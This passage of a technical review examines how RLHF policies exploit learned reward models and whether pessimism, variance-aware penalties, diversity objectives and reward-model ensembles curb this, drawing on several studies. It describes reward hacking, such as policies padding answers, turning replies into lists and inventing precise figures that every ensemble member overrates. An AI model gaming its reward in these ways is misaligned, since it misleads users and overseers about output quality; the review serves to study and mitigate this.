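3. For the rival's outputs, the estimate is at most $u$ too low, so $\hat r - u$ is at least $r - 2u$.

The pessimistic policy therefore falls short of any rival by at most twice the rival's average uncertainty, and its own uncertainty doesn't appear in the bound. For a policy that maximises $\hat r$ alone, the same steps bound the shortfall by $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[u]$. The second term is the average uncertainty of the policy's own outputs, which optimisation tends to increase.

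A familiar answer might have an estimated reward of 5 with a $u$ of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one an estimate of 8 with a $u$ of 6. Plain maximisation selects the unfamiliar answer, whose true reward could be as low as 2. Pessimism selects the familiar answer because its true reward is at least 4.5. However, the unfamiliar answer's true reward could also be as high as 14, and it would remain unknown under a pessimistic policy.

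The most useful policy to compare against is often the reference model. If the reward model's training data came from a similar generator, $u$ should be small on the reference model's outputs, and the guarantee then implies that tuning will do little harm, but not that it will improve the outputs. The argument still holds with a KL penalty, as long as the comparison applies the penalty to both policies.

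*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the gain from pessimism in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represent what a policy does. Plain maximisation needs data that cover every policy it might choose, while pessimism needs data that cover one good comparison policy. The first requirement is unattainable for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of only ten tokens.

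Several papers adapt the argument to human feedback. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* subtracts an uncertainty term from the fitted reward and includes the KL penalty in the optimisation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies pessimism to best-of-n, choosing the output with the highest lower confidence bound rather than the highest score. Its bound on the loss relative to the best possible choice shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, so four times the data halves it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds pessimism into the reward model during training. Its guarantee assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly.

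### When the uncertainty estimate is too small

The proof depends on $u$ being large enough for the outputs that the policy ends up producing. If an ensemble's spread serves as $u$, the exploit with scores of 8, 8 and 8 has a $u$ of zero. If its true reward is 1, the estimate is 7 too high, and the first step of the proof fails by 7. Pessimism then makes the problem slightly worse, because it lowers the rewards of honest answers whose scores differ across the ensemble and leaves this exploit's reward unchanged.

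An estimate of $u$ that is right for most outputs isn't enough either. Among a thousand equally good answers whose scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring answer is overrated by about 3.2 on average. A $u$ of 2 covers the error for about 95% of the answers but almost never for the highest-scoring one, and subtracting 2 from every score does not change which answer is selected. The guarantee needs a bound that holds for all outputs at once, which is much stronger than what a conformal interval, for example, normally provides.

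In theoretical work, the bound usually comes from assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output. Uncertainty is then large for outputs whose features were rare in the data. If 9,900 comparisons inform the weight of one feature and 100 inform that of another, the second weight is about ten times as uncertain. But a neural reward model learns its own features, and it may represent an unfamiliar exploit with the same features as a good answer. The formula would then give low uncertainty for a score that is badly wrong. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes valid uncertainty estimation as a largely open problem when raters differ and data collection adapts to earlier results.

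### Moving less where scores are uncertain

Banerjee and colleagues limit how far the policy may change an uncertain output's probability, rather than lowering that output's reward. They assume that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus an independent normal error, whose variance $\sigma^2(y)$ can differ between outputs. An ordinary policy maximises the estimated reward within a fixed distance of the reference model, measured as the sum of squared changes in probability. A variance-aware policy does the same but multiplies each squared change by the output's variance, so each output's probability changes in proportion to its estimated reward divided by its variance.

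Banerjee and colleagues prove that the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the ordinary one to have a true reward at or below that of the reference model. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of −1, 0 and 1, with an error variance of 9 for the worst output and 1 for the others. The formulas in the proof give a risk of 26% for the ordinary policy and 15% for the variance-aware one. Neither figure depends on the permitted distance, because a smaller step in the same direction is just as likely to lower the true reward, though it lowers it by less. In their own simulation, also with three outputs, the risk was 39% for the ordinary policy and 0.15% for the variance-aware one.

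The proof allows negative probabilities and doesn't require probabilities to sum to 1. The theorem still holds if they must sum to 1, although the variance-aware policy's risk in the example above rises to about 20%. Ruling out negative probabilities changes the solution, which matters for a language model because nearly every possible output starts with a probability close to zero.

For training, Banerjee and colleagues use the output's variance as the weight of its KL penalty. They give the optimum as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/(\beta\sigma^2(y))}$, rescaled to sum to 1, and compare the exponent to the Sharpe ratio, a measure of an investment's return relative to its risk. The derivation divides the whole objective by $\sigma^2(y)$ as if it were the same for every output. Solving the problem without that step gives

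$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{\hat r(y) - c}{\beta \sigma^2(y)} - 1\right)$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The correction matters because scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score can change which outputs the published formula favours, but in the corrected formula $c$ also rises by 100 and nothing changes. A very uncertain output ends up at about $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability, whatever its score. An output with zero variance incurs no KL charge at all, so an exploit that fools every reward model faces less resistance than under an ordinary KL penalty.

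The experiments trained 80 policies with each method for every pairing of a language model with a reward model. In one pairing, the small language model GPT-2 learned from the ten scoring heads, and a separate, larger reward model supplied the true reward. Variance-aware training reduced the share of policies that did no better than the reference model from 29% to 5%, and the variance of the true reward across policies from 0.076 to 0.012. The average true reward was statistically the same, at 0.31 for ordinary policies and 0.34 for variance-aware ones.

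These figures may overstate the method's benefit. The KL weight in the training objective is 1 for ordinary policies and $\sigma^2$ for variance-aware ones, and most of the heads' variances on benchmark answers were above 3. The variance-aware policies may therefore have varied less simply because a stronger penalty kept them close to the reference model. Comparing them with policies trained under a uniformly stronger KL penalty would settle this.

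The six other pairings provide little evidence about exploitation. A commercial language model returned an interval for how a diverse population would rate a text's aesthetic value. The training reward was a random draw from that interval, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. The reward was right on average for every output, so the policy had no systematic error to exploit. The width of the interval also represented disagreement among people, not epistemic uncertainty.

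### Variety as a response to uncertainty

Optimising for the worst case doesn't always narrow a policy. Consider two equally plausible reward functions, one that gives 1 to output A and 0 to output B, and another that does the reverse. Scoring each output by its minimum reward gives both 0, so neither is favoured. But a policy that always produces A earns 0 if the second function is correct, while an even split earns 0.5 on average under either function. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives a similar example for regret, the shortfall from the best possible choice, in which randomising between two options halves the regret of choosing either one.

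GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that diversity is the rational response to uncertainty about the reward. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is ROSA, short for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions. It draws a reward function $R$ from a distribution ρ, draws a set of $n$ outputs from the policy, and scores the set by its best member:

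$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_n \sim \pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\left[\max_i R(y_i)\right]$$

With the two reward functions above and two samples, let $p$ be the probability of output A. The set contains A with probability $1 - (1-p)^2$ and B with probability $1 - p^2$. The average of the two is

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2} + p(1-p)$$

A policy that always gives the same output scores 0.5. An even split scores 0.75, the highest possible value, because half of its pairs contain both outputs and satisfy whichever function is drawn.

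The objective favours variety only when there is more than one reward function and more than one sample. With a single reward function, a policy that always produces the top scorer is optimal however many samples it draws. With many functions but one sample, the objective is the average reward, and every split between A and B earns 0.5. ROSA is therefore a limited remedy for mode collapse, since it creates variety only where reward functions disagree.

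To train the policy, ROSA credits each output with the amount by which it raises the set's best score. Under each reward function, only the top output receives credit, equal to its lead over the second-best score. If two outputs tie for the top, neither receives any. Very large sets usually contain several equally good outputs, so they slow training.

When $m$ functions are equally likely and each rewards a different output, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy gives each of these outputs a probability of $1/m$, for any $n$ of at least 2. They also derive the optimum for unequal probabilities. Applying their formula to two cases gives:

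| Probabilities of the reward functions | Best policy, n = 2 | Best policy, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.41, 0.35, 0.24 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the resulting diversity as calibrated to the uncertainty, but it matches the uncertainty exactly in only one of these cases. A small $n$ can leave out the least likely function's output altogether, and a large $n$ pushes the policy towards an even split. The abstract's claim that ROSA does not sacrifice expected reward also requires equal probabilities. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, always producing the output more likely to be rewarded gives an average reward of 0.8 per output, while the ROSA optimum for $n = 2$ gives 0.68.

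### Experiments with ROSA

In the simplest language-like experiment, a small transformer generated sequences of integers. One reward function gave +1 if every integer had the same parity as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if none did. The other gave the opposite rewards. The two rewards average to zero for every sequence, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training. ROSA's policy satisfied a given reward function about half the time with one sample, and produced both kinds of answer as the number of samples grew.

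Another toy task had six overlapping reward functions with weights from 0.1 to 0.3. Ordinary training with a small entropy bonus settled on the outputs of the most heavily weighted functions, and with a large bonus it also produced outputs that no function favoured. ROSA covered the peaks of all six functions.

GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Four reward functions each required a correct answer within a different range of lengths, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. But some of this variety can be padding. In their example, the model solved $(1+2i)6 - 3i$ correctly in 196 characters in one answer and took 4,245 in another, where it repeated the solution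 several times and added remarks about the uses of complex numbers in engineering. Reward models are known to overrate this kind of padding, and here one of the reward functions explicitly rewarded answers of this length.

The last experiment used unreliable rewards. Each problem had eight judges, each rewarding answers that matched its own target. Six, three or one of the eight had the correct target, and the policy wasn't told which. GX-Chen and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. ROSA held up better than ordinary training and than training on either the minimum of the judges' rewards or their mean minus their standard deviation. It also did better on unseen problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

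This test put the pessimistic methods at a disadvantage. At least two of the eight judges always had a wrong target, so every answer had a minimum reward of zero. With three correct judges, a right answer has a mean reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Subtracting the standard deviation gives a penalised reward of about −0.11, which is lower than the zero for an answer that every judge rejects. Pass@k also favours a policy that spreads its answers. If the judges have eight different targets, one of them correct, and the policy divides its answers evenly among them, a single answer is right 12.5% of the time, but at least one of eight is right 66% of the time.

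None of these experiments tests reward-model exploitation. The experiments with judges come closest, since some judges reward wrong answers and the correct answer is known. But they report only the final pass@k, not whether the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. The judges' errors were also fixed wrong targets, not weaknesses of a learned reward model that a policy could discover and exploit.

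### Avoiding disputed outputs or spreading across them

If the only available outputs are the good answer, with scores of 5, 5 and 5, and the exploit, with scores of 12, 3 and 3, a policy trained on the mean always produces the exploit, and one trained on the minimum or the variance penalty never does. If ROSA treats the three reward models as equally likely reward functions and draws two samples, its best policy produces the exploit 64% of the time. This is because ROSA counts only the better sample under each model. Compared with two good answers, a pair containing the exploit gains 7 points under one model, and it loses 2 points under each of the others only if both samples are the exploit.

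The right policy depends on what the three scores represent. If they are the tastes of three kinds of user, one user in three will love the 12, 3, 3 output, so it isn't an exploit, and a generator that offers several outputs should include it. If they are three estimates of the same user's opinion, the 12 is probably an error, and producing the output most of the time is a mistake. The scores alone don't show which case applies. GX-Chen and colleagues apply ROSA to both, but their argument is much stronger for differences in taste.

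The choice between pessimism and diversity also depends on who chooses among the outputs. ROSA's objective assumes that someone will pick the best of the set according to the reward function that turns out to be true. This is realistic for a user choosing among four pictures, or for a chemist who can test ten candidate molecules. In those settings a few failures do little harm, and pessimism could discard the one candidate worth finding. When the user receives a single answer and cannot check it, nobody makes that selection, so pessimism is safer. If the faulty reward model makes the selection, as in best-of-n, a varied set gives it more chances to pick an exploit.

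## Tests of reward-model ensembles on language models

Pessimism can protect a policy from an exploit only if the members of the ensemble disagree about that exploit. Researchers can't determine mathematically whether they will, so they have had to train policies and compare the proxy reward with the true reward. Most experiments use a large reward model in place of human judges because having people judge every policy at every stage of training would cost too much.

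### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, devised the set-up that later studies adapted. They used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, as the true reward, or gold score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, and measured how the gold score changed as the proxy score rose.

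The gold score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with PPO. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, two simple formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ measures the early gain and $b$ the rate at which exploitation undoes it. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted their results with up to 60,000.

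Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error explains only part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. If a proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward and error are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. Averaging five such proxies with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth, and each extra point then brings 0.83 points of gold reward. But the gold reward never falls in either case. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training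 data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Averaging won't correct this if every proxy has learned the same rule.

Labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and the set-up also can't detect this because it has no labellers. Gao and colleagues add that correlation between reward models may keep the results from carrying over to real settings.

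### Five reward models against one

Coste and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of ensembles in this set-up, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from the open Pythia family. They trained five reward models on the same 46,000 comparisons, starting each from the same pretrained language model and varying only the random starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In one version of the experiment, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

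The best-of-n tests used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With clean labels, ensembles of reward models with 44 million parameters raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all produced gains of this size. With noisy labels, however, the gold score eventually declined under the mean but not under the two pessimistic rules.

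Much of the gain may come from averaging. In the example with independent errors, best-of-n improves the gold reward by 29% more with the average of five proxies than with one proxy. This is close to Coste and colleagues' 30% only by coincidence, but it shows that averaging can produce a gain of this size without pessimism.

Percentage gains are hard to interpret when a score has no natural zero, and the gains look more modest in direct comparisons. With noisy labels, the answer chosen by the 44-million-parameter ensembles had a higher gold score than a single model's choice about 58% of the time. For reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 72% to 74%, so the benefit persisted as the reward models approached the policy in size.

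The two pessimistic rules did less well under PPO, where they reduced exploitation but did not stop it unless a KL penalty was added. A penalty with β = 0.01 was enough, and caused no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a β of 0.2 to stop exploitation, which lowered the final score considerably. They normally trained for 3,000 steps, but the gold score also stayed close to its peak in a 10,000-step run with the small penalty. After PPO, win rates over single reward models ranged from 51% for the mean of the smallest reward models to 63% for the variance penalty.

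The disagreement within the ensemble is the best evidence that pessimism worked as intended. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores rose to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on the mean score, but only to about 1.2 times when it trained with a variance penalty. The first policy was evidently moving towards outputs that some members overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this.

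Weakening the KL penalty can make a model's outputs less varied, which the gold score doesn't measure. If the reference model is equally likely to produce two outputs whose rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy favours the one with the higher reward by odds of $e^5$ (about 148 to 1) when β is 0.2, and $e^{100}$ when β is 0.01. An ensemble that allows developers to weaken the penalty twentyfold may therefore prevent exploitation but worsen mode collapse. Coste and colleagues did not report a measure of variety.

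They also found that a reward model's accuracy on ordinary data was a poor predictor of whether it would resist exploitation. Among the five members trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation losses are equally robust.

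### Human preferences and separate pretraining

Two months after Coste and colleagues published their results, a team at Google reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). The team trained reward models on human preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. For a third task, summarising news without introducing false claims, it used data labelled for whether one text follows from another.

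Their main innovation was to vary the pretraining. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Each run had its own random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A pretraining ensemble combines five reward models from different pretraining runs. A fine-tuning ensemble combines five from the same run, as Coste and colleagues had done.

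Scores from separately trained reward models need a common zero point before they can be combined. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that penalises the squared sum of the scores for each pair of responses. This pulls the sum towards zero without constraining the difference between the two scores.

The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The largest ones agreed with human choices between summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed more under optimisation. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88, but reward models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, and those from other runs at 2.35. About 11% of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when only the fine-tuning seed changed,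 and 24% when the pretraining seed changed too. Two reward models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two from different runs.

Pretraining ensembles were also the better defence. The table shows the share of prompts on which best-of-n produced a better answer than the policy without selection, according to a larger, separately pretrained T5 reward model. All the reward models used for selection had 3 billion parameters.

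| Selection by | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean beat the minimum for both kinds of ensemble on both tasks. Pessimistic rules did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on summaries, perhaps because those models' scores varied more. On summaries in this experiment, the choice of ensemble members generally mattered more than the rule for combining their scores.

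Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from where they started and brought exploitation into the open. For assistant replies, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the smallest reward models with different KL weights. The following scores come from the larger T5 reward model, and both ensembles use the mean:

| Training reward | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
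| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining ensemble | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Halving the penalty lowered the score in all three cases, but far less for the pretraining ensemble. With the largest reward models, the pretraining ensemble's score rose from 2.20 to 2.55, and then to 2.65 at a KL weight of 0.01. The single models' average peaked at 2.32 and then fell to 2.25.

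These scores may overstate how well all the methods work. The judge was not used to train the policies, but it had learned from the same preference data as the reward models it was judging, so it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared answers using PaLM 2, a large language model that had not been trained on those data. Ensembles still did better than single reward models, but this comparison also showed more exploitation under reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the original.

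### Exploits that fool every member

To find out what the policies had learned, Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs themselves. They identified five changes that reinforcement learning had produced with single reward models and with a pretraining ensemble alike:

- **Lists.** About half of the assistant's replies took the form of a list. In the preference data the share was about 8%, among preferred and rejected replies alike.
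- **Longer summaries.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- **Copying.** The longest stretch that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- **Shorter news summaries.** Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote less, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong.
- **Missing numbers.** The same policies left out numerical details.

Most of these habits are much weaker or absent in the preference data. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and the policies exaggerated both tendencies. The lists are harder to explain, because human raters showed no preference for them. Reward models with different pretraining seeds shared whatever flaw made list-format replies score well.

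The growth in lists also shows why variety is no safeguard. An even split between lists and ordinary prose is more varied than a split of 8% to 92%, so a score for format variety would have improved.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to how ensembles extrapolate. Members disagree about borderline cases, where small differences in training decide the score. But far from the training data, they can all extend the same trend and reach the same wrong answer. Suppose five reward models add 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 points for every 100 characters of length. An extra 1,000 characters then raise the mean score by 2 points but the variance by only 0.02, so a variance penalty with λ at 0.5 subtracts only 0.01 points. Because the penalty grows with the square of the added length, it would eventually stop the policy from writing longer responses, but only after about 100,000 extra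 characters.

A year before either study of exploitation, an experiment at DeepMind cast doubt on ensembles whose members share a pretrained model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried to use disagreement between ensemble members to choose which pairs of summaries people should label. If disagreement shows where a reward model needs more data, labelling the pairs with the most disagreement should improve it the most. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model, which had 417 million parameters, and each was trained on its own random half of the data. After 4,096 labels, choosing pairs by disagreement was not significantly better than choosing them at random.

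The method of choosing pairs might have been at fault, so Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained a reward model on the full human dataset and used it to generate the labels, so they knew the exact error of every prediction. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and no more than 0.36 with 42, so disagreement was a weak guide to error, explaining at most 13% of its variation. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated and could predict how divided people would be. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time.

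Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this explanation but show that separate pretraining only partly solves the problem. Their pretraining runs used the same architecture and drew on the same collection of web pages, and their reward models learned from the same human judgements, so many possible sources of shared error remained.

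### Why the studies disagree

Coste and colleagues conclude that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues find that they only reduce it. One reason for the difference is what each study counted as an error. Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model to label the training data and score the outputs, so whatever it preferred was correct by definition. If it overrated long answers, every proxy trained on its labels would learn to do the same, and padding would count as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues could recognise such habits because they used human labels and inspected the outputs.

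Some answers that Coste and colleagues printed suggest that the gold score can miss factual errors. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model repeated several times that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The answers obtained with ensembles did not ramble like this, but five of them gave distances to the same airport ranging from 10.7 to 70 miles. Small reward models can't check a distance, and if they all give higher scores to precise figures, invented ones will score well with the whole ensemble.

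The simulated noise also favoured ensembles. Randomly flipped labels obscure the difference between good and bad answers without favouring any particular kind of answer. Reward models can fit such noise in different ways, and averaging them then cancels some of the error. Human mistakes are often systematic, such as a preference for longer answers, and every member of the ensemble then learns the same mistake.

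Training length is a less certain explanation. Coste and colleagues usually trained for 3,000 steps, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 at each KL weight. They point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its distance from the original policy, so it may also have missed the worst exploits. But Coste and colleagues' extended run remained stable for 10,000 steps, and the two studies used different learning rates, so their step counts are not directly comparable. A longer run would also do little to reveal exploits that the gold model itself rewards.

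The two results are compatible if some of a reward model's errors are unique to it and others are shared by every member of the ensemble. Ensembles reduce the unique errors, which were probably large in Coste and colleagues' experiments with small reward models and random noise, but the policy can still exploit the shared ones. Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion is the better guide for developers who train on human judgements, because those judgements are a likely source of shared errors.

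### Tests on newer models

The reward models in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters and came from language models that are now old. Larger reward models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors aren't necessarily less alike. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the gap between a reward model's scores for the outputs it selected and the scores given by models from other pretraining runs did not close as the models got larger.

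Recent work has updated parts of the picture. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues' variance-aware training made bad policies rarer but left the average true reward about the same. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' approach with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They did not test ensembles, but their theory limits what an ensemble could achieve. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy can gain more than

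$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ at 0.001, the limit set by the data is about $3.6\sigma$. Doubling the comparisons raises it by only 5%.

The limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, including an ensemble. Five reward models trained on the same data may come closer to the limit than one does, but they can't exceed it. The proof assumes that each response's reward is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models do generalise to new responses, so the exact figure doesn't apply to them. Even so, the best gold score that Aouad and colleagues obtained from each proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$,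 as the theory predicts.

**A merged ensemble.** In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) tried to get the benefit of several reward models from one. Their method starts with a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers have several parallel versions (experts) and a router that selects which ones process each token.

1. Copy the feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned language model into eight experts. One is always active, and the router chooses among the other seven.
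2. Train the network on preference data. The always-active expert supplies 75% of each layer's output, and the two, four or six experts that the router selects supply the rest.
3. Average the weights of the eight experts into a single ordinary layer. The always-active expert again counts for 75%, and 1,000 preference pairs determine the shares of the others.

The result is one reward model that runs as fast as any other of its size. Fu and Xue used it to train policies with PPO and a KL weight of 0.01. On TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, they compared it with ensembles of four reward models and with WARM, an earlier method that averages the weights of separately trained reward models. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. The versions trained with four or six selected experts generally reached higher gold scores than the ensembles and WARM. Their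 scores still declined after peaking but ended well above that of an ordinary reward model.

The advantage over the mean ensemble was small when GPT-4.1 nano compared the final answers. The six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The method also depends on a well-chosen weight for the always-active expert. When Fu and Xue reduced that weight from 75% to 10%, the proxy score rose late in training while the gold score fell, the usual sign of exploitation.

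Their baseline was also weak. In a separate test on human judgements of helpfulness, the ordinary TinyLlama reward model picked the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is below chance. The six-expert version picked it 57.6% of the time. An improvement over a poor reward model may not carry over to a good one.

UMM-RM is unlikely to solve the problem of shared errors. All eight experts begin as copies of the same layers, so they are initially less diverse than Eisenstein and colleagues' separately pretrained models. Merging them leaves only one score, so there is no disagreement to use for detecting unreliable rewards. Fu and Xue also trained their gold model on the same preference data as the proxies. If both learned the same bias from those data, exploiting it would raise the gold score and look like an improvement in quality.

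Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of ensemble members' scores alone can detect an error that all members share. Leaving aside constant offsets, they write each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Adding some amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. So if every reward model gives 8 to an exploit whose true quality is 1, no rule for combining the scores can distinguish it from an accurately scored answer whose true quality is 8.

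Correlation also limits what extra members can contribute. If the errors of $J$ members have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the ensemble reduces error only as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J - 1)\rho}$$

independent members would. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. The true value may be somewhat higher. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and their own analysis shows that random mistakes by such a judge look exactly like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

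A further test used five reward models to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems with known answers. At least one attempt was correct for 44 problems. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct attempt for 12 of these, the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each, and the best single reward model for 9. Afrin and Shihab found no reliable difference between the mean and any other rule. Across all possible panels, five reward models selected correct attempts slightly more often than one, and their scores overstated the quality of the chosen attempts considerably less. Only 3% of the small generator's attempts were correct, which left little room for the rules to differ.

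Afrin and Shihab did not find an ensemble that catches shared errors, and they proved that this requires either evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about the errors. They propose comparing the scores with two outside measures of quality whose own errors are unrelated, and deriving a bound on exploitation from the comparison. When they tried this on the mathematics problems, with exact answers as one of the measures, 80 pairs of attempts were far too few to give a useful bound. They estimate that about 100,000 pairs would be needed.

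Open-ended writing has no exact answers to check. Afrin and Shihab tried two held-out reward models from different families as outside measures, and the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For ordinary conversation, outside evidence would probably have to come from new human judgements of the policy's own outputs.

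## Tests of cheaper uncertainty estimates

An ensemble of full reward models requires keeping several large networks in memory and running all of them on every output. Since 2024, researchers have tried to get an uncertainty estimate from a single network instead. Some methods build a small ensemble inside the network, some measure how much an output differs from the training data, and others train the network to predict a range of scores. Measuring difference from the training data doesn't rely on disagreement between models, so it might expose errors that every member of an ensemble shares.

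### Small ensembles inside one network

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) keeps a language model's weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction $BA$ to it, where $A$ has only a few rows and $B$ only a few columns. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five adapters on one language model and used them as five reward models. The number of parameters trained was 4.53% of the total in the smaller of their two language models and 1.25% of the total in the larger.

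Adapters on the same frozen weights tend to give similar scores. To make them differ, Zhai and colleagues stacked the adapters' $A$ matrices into one tall matrix and added a training term that favours a high ratio of its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, to its overall size. For two one-row adapters, the ratio is 1 if both are (1, 0) and 1.41 if they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The term encourages adapters to respond to different features of the text, but they can still make the same mistake. The ranking loss also applies only to the adapters' average score, so each adapter need not predict preferences well, and some of their disagreement may mean little.

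On a reward model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy was 68.5% with full fine-tuning, 71.0% with plain adapters and 72.0% with the diversity term added. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 0.515 to 0.496 and then 0.485. On the smaller model, the diversity term made no difference to accuracy, and calibration error was 0.481 with it and 0.480 without. All these errors are strangely large, since a reward model that ranked 70% of pairs correctly but was only 50% confident in every ranking would have an error of 0.2. The figures are probably not comparable with calibration errors in other studies.

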